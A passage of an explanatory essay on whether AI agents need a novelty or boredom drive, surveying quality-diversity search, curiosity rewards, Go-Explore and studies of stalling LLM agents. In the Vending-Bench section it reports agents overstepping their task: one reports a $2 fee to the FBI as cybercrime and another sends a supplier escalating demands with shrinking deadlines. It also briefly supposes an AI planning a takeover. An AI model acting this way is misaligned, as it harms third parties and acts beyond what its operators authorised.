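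The researchers also tried splitting the score by time, with separate objectives for progress early and late in the run, and this worked about as well in the deceptive maze as splitting the maze by location. Splitting by location may reward novelty indirectly, because a robot that reaches an unexplored region has no competition there, but the split by time takes no account of where the robot went.

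Boldi and colleagues conclude that quality-diversity methods generally explore better when a problem isn't deceptive. They tested this in a maze where the aim was to find robots that reach as many places as possible using little energy. MAP-Elites explored more of the maze than lexicase selection with objectives split by time. But lexicase selection with 64 objectives split by location did better than MAP-Elites, so the result depended heavily on how the objectives were split.

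These experiments are small, with ten runs per method. Boldi and colleagues also report that lexicase selection often had a higher QD score, which is the total performance over all the filled cells of a grid. The QD score deserves less weight than whether a method solved the problem, because *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity* (Feiden and Garcke, 2023) found that the score poorly predicts whether a method will solve a maze.

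Other studies of lexicase selection have found mixed results from adding novelty. Jundt and Helmuth (2019), in *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search*, evolved short programs to solve beginners' programming exercises, with 100 runs for each method and problem. Novelty search alone solved only two of the nine problems they tried it on, and lexicase selection did much better. Adding novelty scores to lexicase selection made little difference over 300 generations but produced significantly more solutions over 1,000. This suggests that rewarding novelty can help once a search has run for a long time, when stalling is most likely. In contrast, Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria (2021), in *An Exploration of Exploration*, found evidence that adding novelty scores can make lexicase selection explore less.

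Boldi and Spector later helped to develop the algorithm in *Dominated Novelty Search*, which rewards unusual behaviour and outperformed earlier quality-diversity methods on standard tests. Rewarding novelty is clearly useful in some searches, but lexicase selection keeps a varied population without rewarding variety. Both methods preserve alternatives that a single overall score would eliminate.

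### Search rules and drives

In Lehman and Stanley's maze, novelty was a rule that the program used to decide which robots to copy. The robots could not have sought out new places, because their sensors gave them no information about where earlier robots had been. Similarly, a dog breeder who prefers unusual coats will end up with unusual dogs, even though the dogs don't care about coats.

The success of novelty search is therefore not evidence that an agent must enjoy novelty to solve a deceptive problem. This holds even if the whole search program counts as the agent. Novelty search would then have a novelty drive, but MAP-Elites, which would have very little of that drive, and lexicase selection, which would have none, both solved a deceptive maze.

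Someone who thinks the drive is necessary could reply that an AI attempting a takeover might be a single long-lived agent, with no outside program to discard its stale plans and copy its unusual ones. Such an agent would need an internal rule that pushes it towards new things, which sounds like a drive. It is possible to build one, and *BR-NS* (2021) proposes replacing the archive of novelty search with a mechanism inspired by research on curiosity in learning agents.

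The reply is right that the agent would need a rule like this, but it could use one without valuing novelty. Someone planning a fundraising campaign can write down fifty ideas, sort them by cost and audience, develop the best of each kind, and throw the list away once the money is raised. An AI could similarly keep a population of plans in its files and run MAP-Elites on them. The AI choosing between the plans would be the only agent involved. Programs that combine evolutionary search with language models already do something similar.

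A single agent is at a disadvantage because it can't fail as many times. Just building the map for the six-legged robot took millions of simulated gaits. An agent acting in the real world often can't undo a failed attempt, and it can rehearse a plan only if it can predict the results well enough. But a drive to seek novelty would not give it more attempts or better predictions.

These results strengthen the claim that something must redirect effort. The hill climber, goal-based search in the hard maze, and lexicase selection with one objective usually got stuck, and none of them reliably preserved alternatives to what currently looked best.

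There are counterexamples to the claim that this something must be a drive, both among search methods (lexicase selection) and among agents (the damaged robot, though its task was narrow). The claim could still hold for agents that haven't yet learned what their options are.

The claim that the drive must resemble the human one is even weaker, but it points to a real difficulty, because someone has to decide which differences matter. In the five-bit trap, MAP-Elites gets stuck if it is given the wrong feature. People chose the features in most of these experiments, and an AI might need something like human judgement to choose them well. Cully and colleagues tested how much the choice mattered for their robot by picking six features at random from a list of 63. The robot recovered about as well as before, although people had written the list.

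## Does an agent need a novelty drive while it is learning?

An agent must already know a lot to explore by calculation or by running a search over plans in its files. Steven Byrnes thinks an agent that is just starting to learn needs a novelty drive. He told Taylor that a developer who cared only about capability would later let boredom fade to zero, because by then the AI would have learned more flexible strategies that serve the same purpose.

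### A drive for beginners

Byrnes gives his reasons in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, a post he last revised in January 2026. He divides the brain into two parts. More than 90 per cent of it, including the cortex, starts out producing useless signals and learns during life. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, carries out instincts that are written in the genes, and sends rewards to the part that learns. A squirrel's brainstem might reward it for burying nuts, and a person's might reward them for gaining status. Byrnes calls the sources of these rewards innate drives. He expects people to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, on the same plan, and sorts its possible drives into three categories:

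- Category A contains whatever general intelligence requires. His candidates include curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to people, language and technology.
- Category B contains all other human drives, such as those behind love, guilt, disgust, hunger and the fear of spiders.
- Category C contains anything else a programmer might invent, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance.

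By default, he expects an AGI to have drives from Categories A and C but not from B. He keeps social instincts out of Category A because people can have very unusual ones and still have general intelligence. He has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths who understood the world, themselves and science, and who could make elaborate plans and carry them out. His other examples are people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a woman known as SM, who lacks a brain structure called the amygdala and has hardly any negative social emotions.

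These cases are good evidence that intelligence doesn't depend on the usual social instincts, but they aren't evidence about curiosity, since Byrnes doesn't suggest that any of these people lack it. He argues that an AGI needs curiosity at first because a beginner can't yet know that learning is useful. An experienced AGI that is trying to invent a better solar cell will look for surprises because this has worked before. An AGI that has just started has no such experience, so something has to push it towards new information.

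Curiosity alone might push an AGI in a useless direction. Byrnes imagines one that spends eternity finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignores people and technology. He therefore suspects that an AGI would also need a drive to attend to human things, much as newborn babies attend to faces and speech. This drive too might be necessary only early in training.

Byrnes also argues from experience in machine learning, where he thinks curiosity drives seem essential to good performance. His example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

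### Why random play fails

Programs learn such games by reinforcement learning. The program acts, sometimes receives a reward, and adjusts itself to make the actions that led to the reward more likely. Until it receives its first reward, it acts more or less at random, which is enough for it to start learning if random actions soon earn points.

Random actions rarely lead to a reward in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player climbs through underground rooms, collects keys and avoids deadly obstacles. According to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), even a perfect player may go hundreds of steps between rewards. A player acting at random finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million.

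The difficulty grows very quickly with distance to the reward. If a player must make ten correct choices in a row, with six options each time, random play succeeds about once in 60 million tries. With twenty choices, it succeeds about once in 3.7 quadrillion tries. Until it succeeds, the program has no reward to learn from.

Early programs could not reliably get out of the first room. Later ones without any special method of exploring averaged about 2,500 points, roughly half the human average of 4,753. Programs without curiosity could therefore make some progress in the game, but they stalled well below the level of an ordinary player.

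### Rewards for the unfamiliar

One solution is to add an intrinsic reward, a bonus for new or surprising experiences, to the points from the game:

total reward = points from the game + bonus

The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a situation before. If the bonus is 1/√n on the n-th visit, the agent gets 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. This is a drive in the full sense because the agent receives the bonus whether or not the visit helps it score.

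Counting is difficult when almost every screen differs slightly from every earlier one. Burda and colleagues solved this with *random network distillation*, which uses two neural networks:

bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Here x is the current screen. The network f has random connections that never change, and it turns any screen into a meaningless list of numbers. The network f̂ learns to reproduce that list for the screens the agent sees. Its error shrinks on familiar kinds of screen but stays large on unfamiliar ones, so the error measures novelty. If f gives (3, 1) for a new screen and f̂ outputs (1, 2), the bonus is 2² + 1² = 5. After many similar screens, f̂ might output (2.9, 1.1), and the bonus falls to 0.02.

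The researchers tested this on six Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. They compared it with two versions of the same learning method, one with no bonus and one with a bonus for failing to predict what would happen next.

| Game | No bonus | Bonus for failed predictions | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
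| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

Random network distillation more than tripled the score in Montezuma's Revenge and made a large difference in Private Eye and Venture, but it had little effect in the other three games. In a separate test, agents that received only the bonus and no points still found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

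### Captivated by noise

Agents given a bonus for failed predictions did worse in Montezuma's Revenge than agents given no bonus. Researchers had long suspected that such a bonus could leave an agent watching television static forever, because it could never predict the next pattern of dots.

Burda and colleagues saw this happen inside the game. They had made the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action, so an agent at the edge of a room couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the neighbouring room. It ended up moving back and forth between the two rooms, collecting a bonus for each surprise.

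Random network distillation avoids this trap because the agent learns to predict the output of a fixed network instead of the future. The fixed network always gives the same list for the same screen, so the agent has a right answer to learn. Other researchers had proposed rewarding improvements in prediction instead of errors, and Danckert and Elpidorou suggest that human boredom tracks something similar. Burda and colleagues found that such methods required too much computation to use on a large scale. A novelty drive does need to be selective, as Yudkowsky's example of the recoloured video game suggests, but here the selectivity came from copying a random network, which has no obvious counterpart in human boredom.

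A novelty drive can also keep influencing an agent after it has stopped being useful. Once Burda and colleagues' agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it often began taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They suggest that it did this because dangerous situations are hard to reach and so remained rare in its experience. This behavior is a reason to let the drive fade, as Byrnes recommends.

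The bonus also could not replace planning. The first level has six locked doors but only four keys, each key works once, and the player must open the two doors at the end to finish. The player therefore has to leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would earn points immediately. The agent rarely left them shut, because the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh those points. An agent that knew the layout could work out, without any curiosity, that it needed to save two keys.

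### Going back before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, attributed much of the difficulty of exploration to poor memory. Suppose an agent gets a bonus for reaching new places and comes to a fork. It explores part of the left corridor, then happens to spend a long time in the right one and forgets how to get back to where it left off. It has already used up the bonus near the fork, so nothing leads it left again. The researchers call this *detachment*. In *derailment*, the agent tries to return to a promising place, but the random actions meant to help it explore knock it off course.

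Their algorithm, Go-Explore, separates returning from exploring:

1. The program keeps an archive of situations it has reached and the actions that led to each. It treats similar-looking screens as the same situation.
2. It picks a situation from the archive, favouring those it has visited less often.
3. It returns there directly by loading a saved copy of the game.
4. It takes 100 random actions, usually repeating the previous one so that it keeps moving in one direction.
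5. It adds any new situations to the archive, replaces old routes with better ones, and goes back to the second step.

The recorded routes work only if the game unfolds the same way each time, so in a second phase the researchers trained a player to cope with unpredictability. The player started near the end of a successful route, and once it did as well as the recording, they moved the starting point to earlier in the route.

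The resulting player averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, against 11,618 for the best earlier method. In Pitfall!, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same conditions, it averaged 6,954. When the researchers also told the program which features mattered, such as the room, the player's position and the keys, the average in Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1.7 million, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

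The player in the second phase never received a reward for novelty. It learned from the records of another process, which restarted more often from rarely visited situations. That preference was a search rule, like the one in Lehman and Stanley's maze, and the finished player did not need to have it itself.

In a more direct comparison of the two approaches, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and received a reward only when it succeeded. Go-Explore soon found ways to reach all four shelves, and in 99 per cent of runs the second phase produced a reliable robot. Another learner received a bonus for reaching rarely visited situations, which were described in the same way as for Go-Explore. It never earned the reward for placing the object in 2 billion frames of training.

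That learner had an incentive to explore. In all 20 runs that Ecoffet and colleagues analysed, the robot discovered how to grasp the object, and grasping often carried one of the highest bonuses available. But in 18 of those runs, it grasped the object at most a tenth as often as it merely touched it. It seems it could not repeat its discovery reliably enough to build on it.

Agent57, another program from 2020, succeeded with a form of curiosity that rewarded novelty both within a single game and across many games. It beat average human scores on all 57 games in the standard Atari set at about the same time as Go-Explore reached the equivalent milestone. Agent57 trained for 100 billion frames and learned from its scores how much weight to give novelty, which resembles the gradual handover that Byrnes describes. Ecoffet and colleagues note that it faced easier conditions, because its games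 did not randomly repeat actions. Even so, Agent57 achieved much the same result with an intrinsic reward as Go-Explore did without one.

### Which part does the work?

Go-Explore combines an archive, a preference for less familiar starting points and a burst of exploration after each return. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) point out in *First Go, then Post-Explore* that its inventors never tested the burst of exploration by switching it off in an otherwise identical program. Yang's team ran that test with agents that had to learn to reach every part of a small world. Both versions favoured less visited places as destinations, but only one took random actions after arriving.

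*When to Go, and When to Explore* (2022) found that agents that explored after reaching their destination learned to reach more places in all five test worlds, though in the two with simulated physics the others had roughly caught up by the end. Without this step, an agent could travel to the edge of known territory, stop there and learn nothing new. A preference for unfamiliar destinations therefore did little on its own. How much the agent explored on the way mattered much less, and results suffered only when it acted entirely at random, because it then hardly ever arrived.

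The exploration itself can be random, at least in some environments. Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022), in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, used Go-Explore to look for places where players could fall through the floor or get stuck in walls. On a map 1.5 kilometres across, they compared random actions with an agent that got the bonus from random network distillation. Both could restart from the same kinds of saved positions. The agent with the bonus did better at first but later fell behind random actions. Lu and colleagues suggest that it may have kept preferring the kinds of areas where it had earned bonuses.

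They also compared two ways of choosing where the agent should restart. One favoured positions close to unreached places on a list, and the other favoured rarely visited positions. The first reached the listed places fastest, but the second found far more places overall, including some where no player was supposed to be. So someone who knows what to look for has less need of a preference for novelty.

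Random actions are not always enough. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023) tested a similar method on a simulated walking robot in a maze. The robot never succeeded without exploring further after it reached its chosen goal, and it did poorly when it explored with random actions instead of an exploration policy trained on intrinsic rewards. This is probably because random leg movements seldom take a robot anywhere, while random steps in a video game do move the character.

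Byrnes is right that a beginner needs something to make it explore when rewards are rare, and an intrinsic reward is a good way to provide it. But the Atari results don't show that the learner needs a drive to explore. Go-Explore did as well or better with an archive of saved situations, a rule for choosing which to start from, and random actions. It could also reload a saved situation as often as it liked, which a newborn animal or a robot in the real world can't do. Reloading was not essential, because a version that had to play its way back to saved situations still averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge, though it too was told which features of the game mattered.

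### Starting from human text

All these methods come from a time when an agent usually learned each task from scratch, starting with random behaviour. Researchers still study intrinsic rewards, but developers now commonly start with a large language model that has already learned to predict enormous amounts of human text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model much of the knowledge that people have written down. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make it better at coding, using a computer or other work.

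A language model begins with the results of centuries of human exploration, including advice on when to give up and try something else. This removes much of the problem that Byrnes wants curiosity to solve, just as someone who has read a guide to Montezuma's Revenge doesn't need to find the first key by chance.

Pretraining also avoids the problem of the agent that stares at clouds. The developers choose the text and the model learns to predict what comes next in it, so it needs neither curiosity to find the material nor a special drive to pay attention to people. Byrnes's argument concerns an AGI that starts out knowing nothing about the world, whereas a pretrained model already knows something about the world when it begins to act.

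People needed curiosity to produce the text the model learns from, but Taylor's claim is about what the AI itself must have. A student can learn chemistry from a textbook without sharing the passion of the chemists who made the discoveries. Still, the model may pick up some of the curiosity of the people it imitates, even if its training includes no novelty bonus.

### When practice narrows the search

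Reinforcement learning can make a language model more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. A common method gives the model several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is better than the rest, so the model learns nothing. A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 0.16 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so the hardest problems almost never contribute to its training.

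Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, measured this limit on 606 hard coding problems. Before reinforcement learning, a small model with 4 billion parameters solved 69 per cent of them at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best existing training method they tested raised its single-attempt success rate to 64 per cent, but did not get past the 69 per cent ceiling. After ordinary training, the model came close to solving on the first attempt what it had previously solved only occasionally, and many further attempts added little.

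The researchers tried to fix this by rewarding variety, using two bonuses that others had proposed in 2025. One rewarded the model for being less certain about what to write next. The other adapted random network distillation, the bonus that had worked so well in Montezuma's Revenge, to reward unfamiliar sequences of text after a failed attempt. Both made the model's output more varied, but neither got the model past the ceiling, and the second did worse than training without any bonus.

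Szot and colleagues explain that different words often lead to the same result. A model can write the same faulty program with slightly different syntax, or tap the same button on a phone at sixteen slightly different points. The model earns the bonus for these variations, although it has tried only one idea.

Their own method makes the model vary its plans. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy, and the training program makes the strategy more random than the rest of the output. The program also sometimes shows the model a strategy that failed and prompts it to criticize that strategy and write a new one. In one phone task, a model had to create a note with the file extension .txt, which required opening a menu. Ordinary sampling produced taps at slightly different places on the file name. With varied strategies, the taps covered several parts of the screen, and one of them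 opened the menu.

The coding model trained in this way solved 73 per cent of the problems on a single attempt, more than it had originally managed in 2,048. The researchers trained separate models for three other kinds of work. On unfamiliar tasks of all four kinds, the models trained with varied strategies did best:

| Success on unfamiliar tasks | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Varied strategies |
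|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Using a phone | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Tidying a simulated home | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Using apps through software tools | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

The models were rewarded only for completing their tasks. The training program pushed them to try something different by showing them failed strategies, and it stopped doing this once training was over. This is evidence that agents don't need a novelty drive even during training, although it doesn't show how well finished agents explore.

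The method depends on the model's ability to think of different strategies. On the hardest coding problems, a model with 600 million parameters succeeded at almost nothing with or without the method, while models with 4 and 8 billion improved. These models are all small, so their exact ceilings provide little evidence about the most capable systems of 2026. The coding problems also came with tests that showed whether the model had succeeded. In a field where nobody can yet recognise a good answer, a learner would need some other way to decide which new strategies to keep.

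## Do today's AI agents stall because nothing in them acts like boredom?

A language model can work as an agent when a harness lets it use tools, shows it the results and prompts it for its next action. Such agents sometimes stall much as the argument from boredom predicts, repeating a useless action or sticking with a poor choice long after most people would have given up. But they may stall for reasons other than a missing drive. An agent may have lost track of what happened, its training may have rewarded bad habits, its harness may keep returning it to the same plan, or the model may not be capable enough. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and researchers have tried several.

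### Breakdowns at a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. They had to find suppliers, order by email, get the machine restocked, set prices and collect the cash. None of these tasks is difficult, but a run could last 2,000 messages. Each model had five runs, and one person did the task once for comparison.

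The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, compared with $844 for the person. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, and every model, on average, stopped selling before the run ended.

The trouble usually began with a small mistake. The agent tried to restock on the morning of the delivery date in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. It got an error and, instead of checking again later, jumped to a drastic conclusion. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent declared the business closed, found that a $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent accused a supplier of keeping its money, even though the supplier had delivered the goods, and sent daily demands with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. An o3-mini agent started typing out the names of its tools instead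 of using them, and didn't manage to use one again for about 1,300 messages.

An aversion to repetition might have helped the o3-mini agent. It would not have helped another Sonnet agent, which did change course but had misdiagnosed its problem. That agent blamed its poor sales on the machine's location and went looking for permits for a new site, although the actual problem was that it had not understood how to stock the machine.

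Running a vending machine isn't very open-ended either. In its best run, Sonnet followed much the same routine every day, while o3-mini came to spend long periods just waiting for the next day. An agent that got bored easily might do worse at this job.

In one run, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent decided early on that its business had failed and stopped doing anything useful. More than 700 messages later it begged, "Please, give me something to do", and offered to search for cat videos. It then began to narrate its own actions as fiction and wrote that "a tiny spark of curiosity" remained. When it checked its inbox, it realized from the date of an old email that its goods must have arrived, so it restocked its vending machine and made some sales. This fits the idea that models pick up something like boredom from human writing, but the model may only have been imitating stories about bored robots.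 About a hundred messages also passed between its plea and its discovery, so the apparent boredom may not have led to the recovery.

Backlund and Petersson also ran GPT-4o mini without the daily fee. Sales did not rise, and the agent seemed to get stuck repeatedly waiting for the next day. An agent that wanted to make money would have wanted it just as much without the fee. Its idleness therefore looks more like a weak pursuit of any goal, as in KD after his strokes, than a specific lack of boredom. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only five runs and their results varied widely.

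### Did the agents forget?

An agent that can no longer see its earlier attempts may repeat them. The vending agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of their history, though they could save notes and search them.

The breakdowns don't seem to be caused by a full memory, because agents did not stop selling at about the time their memory filled up. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled up, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with one of 10,000.

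This is good evidence that a full memory was not the only cause, but it does not rule out poor use of memory. Sonnet wrote a long summary of every day's business and never reread any of them, so they were of little use to it.

In other cases, an agent repeated an action it had just seen fail. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated kitchen that had to cool a mug in the fridge and put it on the coffee machine. The agent found the mug but was not at the fridge. It ended its run by giving the cooling command five times in a row, and each time the reply was "Nothing happens." Forgetting can hardly explain this, since the last failure was always the most recent thing the agent had read.

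### What training rewards

Ye and colleagues suspected the agents' training. To test this, they needed a way to measure exploration separately from success, so they listed the facts that a good explorer should be able to discover in each simulated world. These checkpoints were places, objects and things one can do, such as opening a drawer. An agent's score was:

coverage = checkpoints the agent found / all checkpoints

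The researchers placed each model in three text-based worlds (a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game), gave it no task and told it to explore for up to 100 steps. An agent that found 6 out of 20 checkpoints would score 30 per cent.

| Model | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on task success | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-4B after training on task success | 18.8% |
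| Llama 3.1-8B | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% |

The Qwen and Llama models, small open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, often went round in circles or stopped early. After training that rewarded only completed tasks, the two Qwen models explored even less. In one bedroom, a model trained this way looked around once and typed "done", apparently because it had no task to complete. It then wrote a vague description of bedrooms in general.

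Every model received instructions saying that it was a curious agent and should investigate systematically. Coverage therefore measures how well a model explores when asked, and gives little evidence of whether it would want to explore otherwise.

Good exploration had practical value. The researchers gave each model's notes to the same untrained Qwen3-4B agent and had it attempt tasks in those worlds. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised the agent's success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average. Notes from the small models lowered it slightly, presumably because they were so patchy that they only distracted the agent.

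Ye and colleagues then trained the Qwen models on a mixture of runs, with five rewarded for completing a task for every one rewarded for coverage. In the bedroom, a model trained on this mixture used 49 steps and found 87 per cent of the checkpoints. For example, it failed to pick up a laptop while holding a book, and so learned that it could carry only one object at a time.

The mixture also helped when the models went straight to a task. Qwen3-4B succeeded in 77.2 per cent of tasks, up from 73.9 per cent with training on success alone. When it could explore first, it succeeded in 79.5 per cent. Among failed attempts, the rate of repeated actions fell from 63.4 per cent with training on success alone to 24.9 per cent with the mixture, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from zero to 20.1 per cent.

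More exploration was not always better. Qwen3-4B succeeded in just 48.7 per cent of tasks when the researchers rewarded it only for coverage. In the household world, ten exploration runs for every task run produced a 60.9 per cent success rate, compared with 90.5 per cent for the usual mixture.

These results are the best evidence so far that stalling agents lack something like a drive. The reward for coverage resembles an intrinsic reward, and models that received it repeated themselves much less. But they received it only in runs where the instructions asked them to explore. The models may have learned a skill, such as checking what an action does before relying on it, and used it in other tasks because it was useful. Szot and colleagues also got small models past their limits by making them vary their strategies, while rewarding only success.

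The agent in the kitchen also had a sufficient reason to try something else, because its goal was a cold mug and repeating a command that did nothing would not produce one. Boredom might have made it switch, but pursuing its goal sensibly would have too.

### Choosing between two partners

An experiment in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to distinguishing a missing drive from a missing calculation. An agent had to pass each of 50 simple arithmetic questions to one of two partners. It did not know that partner A answered correctly 60 per cent of the time and partner B 50 per cent. In every round, the instructions listed how many questions each partner had received and how many it had got right, so the agent did not have to remember their records. The instructions also included a reminder that the agent might not yet have tried one of the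 partners enough.

The researchers ran this 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and compared the models with the upper confidence bound rule. The rule mostly chose A but kept trying B. The models tended to settle on one partner within a few rounds and give it almost all the remaining questions, and in many runs that partner was B. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two but often settled early too. Qwen sometimes kept choosing A even when A was right only 10 per cent of the time.

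An agent can get stuck like this if it asks each partner one question and from then on always picks the one with the better record. If A gets its question wrong and B gets its question right, A's record is 0 per cent. B's record can never fall that low, so the agent never asks A again. This leaves the agent stuck with the worse partner from the start in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent of runs.

An agent with good judgement can still settle on B, because the partners are so similar. Even an agent that gave each of them 25 questions would find B ahead about one time in five. The mistake was to commit after only a few rounds. It made a fairly small difference here, since 50 questions to A produce 30 correct answers on average, compared with 25 for B.

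An agent that grew tired of B would eventually go back to A. To test whether anything else would make an agent go back, Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen and tried different kinds of help. This time, one partner was right 60 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. They counted the runs in which the agent chose the worse partner for most of the last ten questions.

| Who or what chose the partner | Runs that ended with the worse partner |
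|---|---|
| The model alone | 50.0% |
| The model, with the formula for the rule | 23.3% |
| The model, with scores from a calculator | 0% |
| The rule itself, without the model | 0% |

Without help, the model ended up with the right partner no more often than a coin toss would. Knowing the formula helped, but the model could not apply it reliably. The problem disappeared once a calculator worked out the scores, even though the researchers had not changed the model or given it any new reward.

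The formula includes a bonus for the less familiar partner, so the researchers arguably supplied a taste for novelty from outside. But the model still made the final choice, and it used the scores to pick a reliable partner. At least for this small model on this simple task, what was missing was a calculation. Choi and colleagues did not report the same test with GPT-5, which may have settled early for other reasons.

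They conclude that poor exploration is a structural limitation of current agents, not just a weakness of less capable ones. Part of their evidence is a discussion group of four models, in which GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions and almost never tried the other two. Qwen had been the most accurate of the three other models before the discussions began, so what looks like another case of blind loyalty was a reasonable choice, even if GPT-5 had hardly checked it.

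How agents chose partners mattered less in a group of stronger models. With the original four models, agents that used a selection rule with a bonus for uncertainty ended up answering 58 per cent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 46 per cent for agents that chose for themselves. With GPT-5, GPT-4 and two smaller members of the GPT-5.4 family, the figures were 77 and 72 per cent. Choi and colleagues suggest that picking the best partner matters less when all the candidates are good.

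### New ideas that lead nowhere

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that agents' work was unconventional in one respect, which is not what we would expect if they stalled because they lacked a taste for novelty. The researchers ran agents on ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction programs. Each run was limited to eight hours and ten completed attempts. The researchers then searched the hundreds or thousands of published human solutions to each competition for those most similar to the agent's, and had GPT-5 rate how different the agent's approach was from them on a scale from 0 to 4.

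The GPT-5 agent's solutions scored 1.42 on average for how unusual they were. Human solutions good enough for a gold medal scored 0.74, silver 0.52 and bronze 0.29. But only 17 of the agent's 80 runs performed well enough for any medal. Solutions by an agent based on the smaller Qwen3-32B were about as unusual as the human gold-medal solutions, and they reached medal level even less often than the GPT-5 agent's.

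The comparison is slightly uneven, because the people with medal-level solutions submitted them after the competition ended and could build on what had already worked. And a stuck agent needs to try something different from its own last attempt, which is not the same as being different from other people.

Bhushan and colleagues separately measured how much each new attempt differed from the agent's earlier ones, and found that this novelty fell as a run went on. It also fell among human competitors, but more slowly. People do get bored, so a fall in novelty doesn't show that boredom is missing. Repeating earlier approaches can also be sensible when little time is left. In both people and agents, changes in novelty had almost no relation to changes in performance.

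One run does look like real stalling. A GPT-5 agent had to identify diseases in photographs of cassava leaves. By its fourth attempt, it had found an approach unlike anything in the human solutions. It spent the rest of the run refining it and got the same accuracy six times in a row. Bhushan and colleagues write that the agent had no "signal that its current paradigm has a ceiling".

In Elpidorou's account, boredom gives such a signal. The run supports the claim that something must redirect an agent's effort. But six identical scores in a row are easy to detect, and a rule to start over after three attempts without improvement would have interrupted the agent halfway through.

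The harness may have contributed to the stalling as much as the model did. It always picked the highest-scoring solution so far and prompted the model to improve it, much like the hill climber in the five-bit trap. Even a model that acted bored with an approach would have been given the same one again. However, when the researchers compared this strategy with two others in another harness, using Qwen3-32B on three of the competitions, novelty soon fell to similar levels under all three strategies. They suspect that other parts of the harness matter more, such as how it passes information from one attempt to the next.

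A signal to abandon an approach would not have been enough on its own. The researchers looked at 92 attempts that were among both the most unusual and the worst. After 87 per cent of them, the agent kept refining the same approach, typically with no effect on performance. But abandoning the approach did not close the performance gap either. An agent also needs a better idea to move on to. Boredom-prone people who want to do something else but cannot get started are in a similar position.

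### How far behind the frontier were these agents?

All four studies mainly used models that were well behind the best ones of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Study | Main models | Age of the newest in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Backlund and Petersson | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 | about 22 months |
| Choi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4, GPT-5 | 16 months |
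| Bhushan and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, GPT-5 | 16 months |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1-8B, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.5 | about a year |

A model's age and size matter. Claude Opus 4.5 found about three times as many checkpoints as the small open models did with the same instructions. It was also the newest model in any of the main experiments, and the clearest cases of looping come from models that are small or old.

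Newer results on the vending machine test give a rough idea of the progress since then. Andon Labs, the company behind the original test, now runs a harder version that lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it adds suppliers who act against the agent's interests, deliveries that fail and customers who demand refunds. Agents still start with $500. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard lists average final balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra and $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235.

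These sums are not directly comparable with those of 2025, because the test has changed. But with averages this high, few agents can have given up after a few weeks, as many did in the original test. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra earned.

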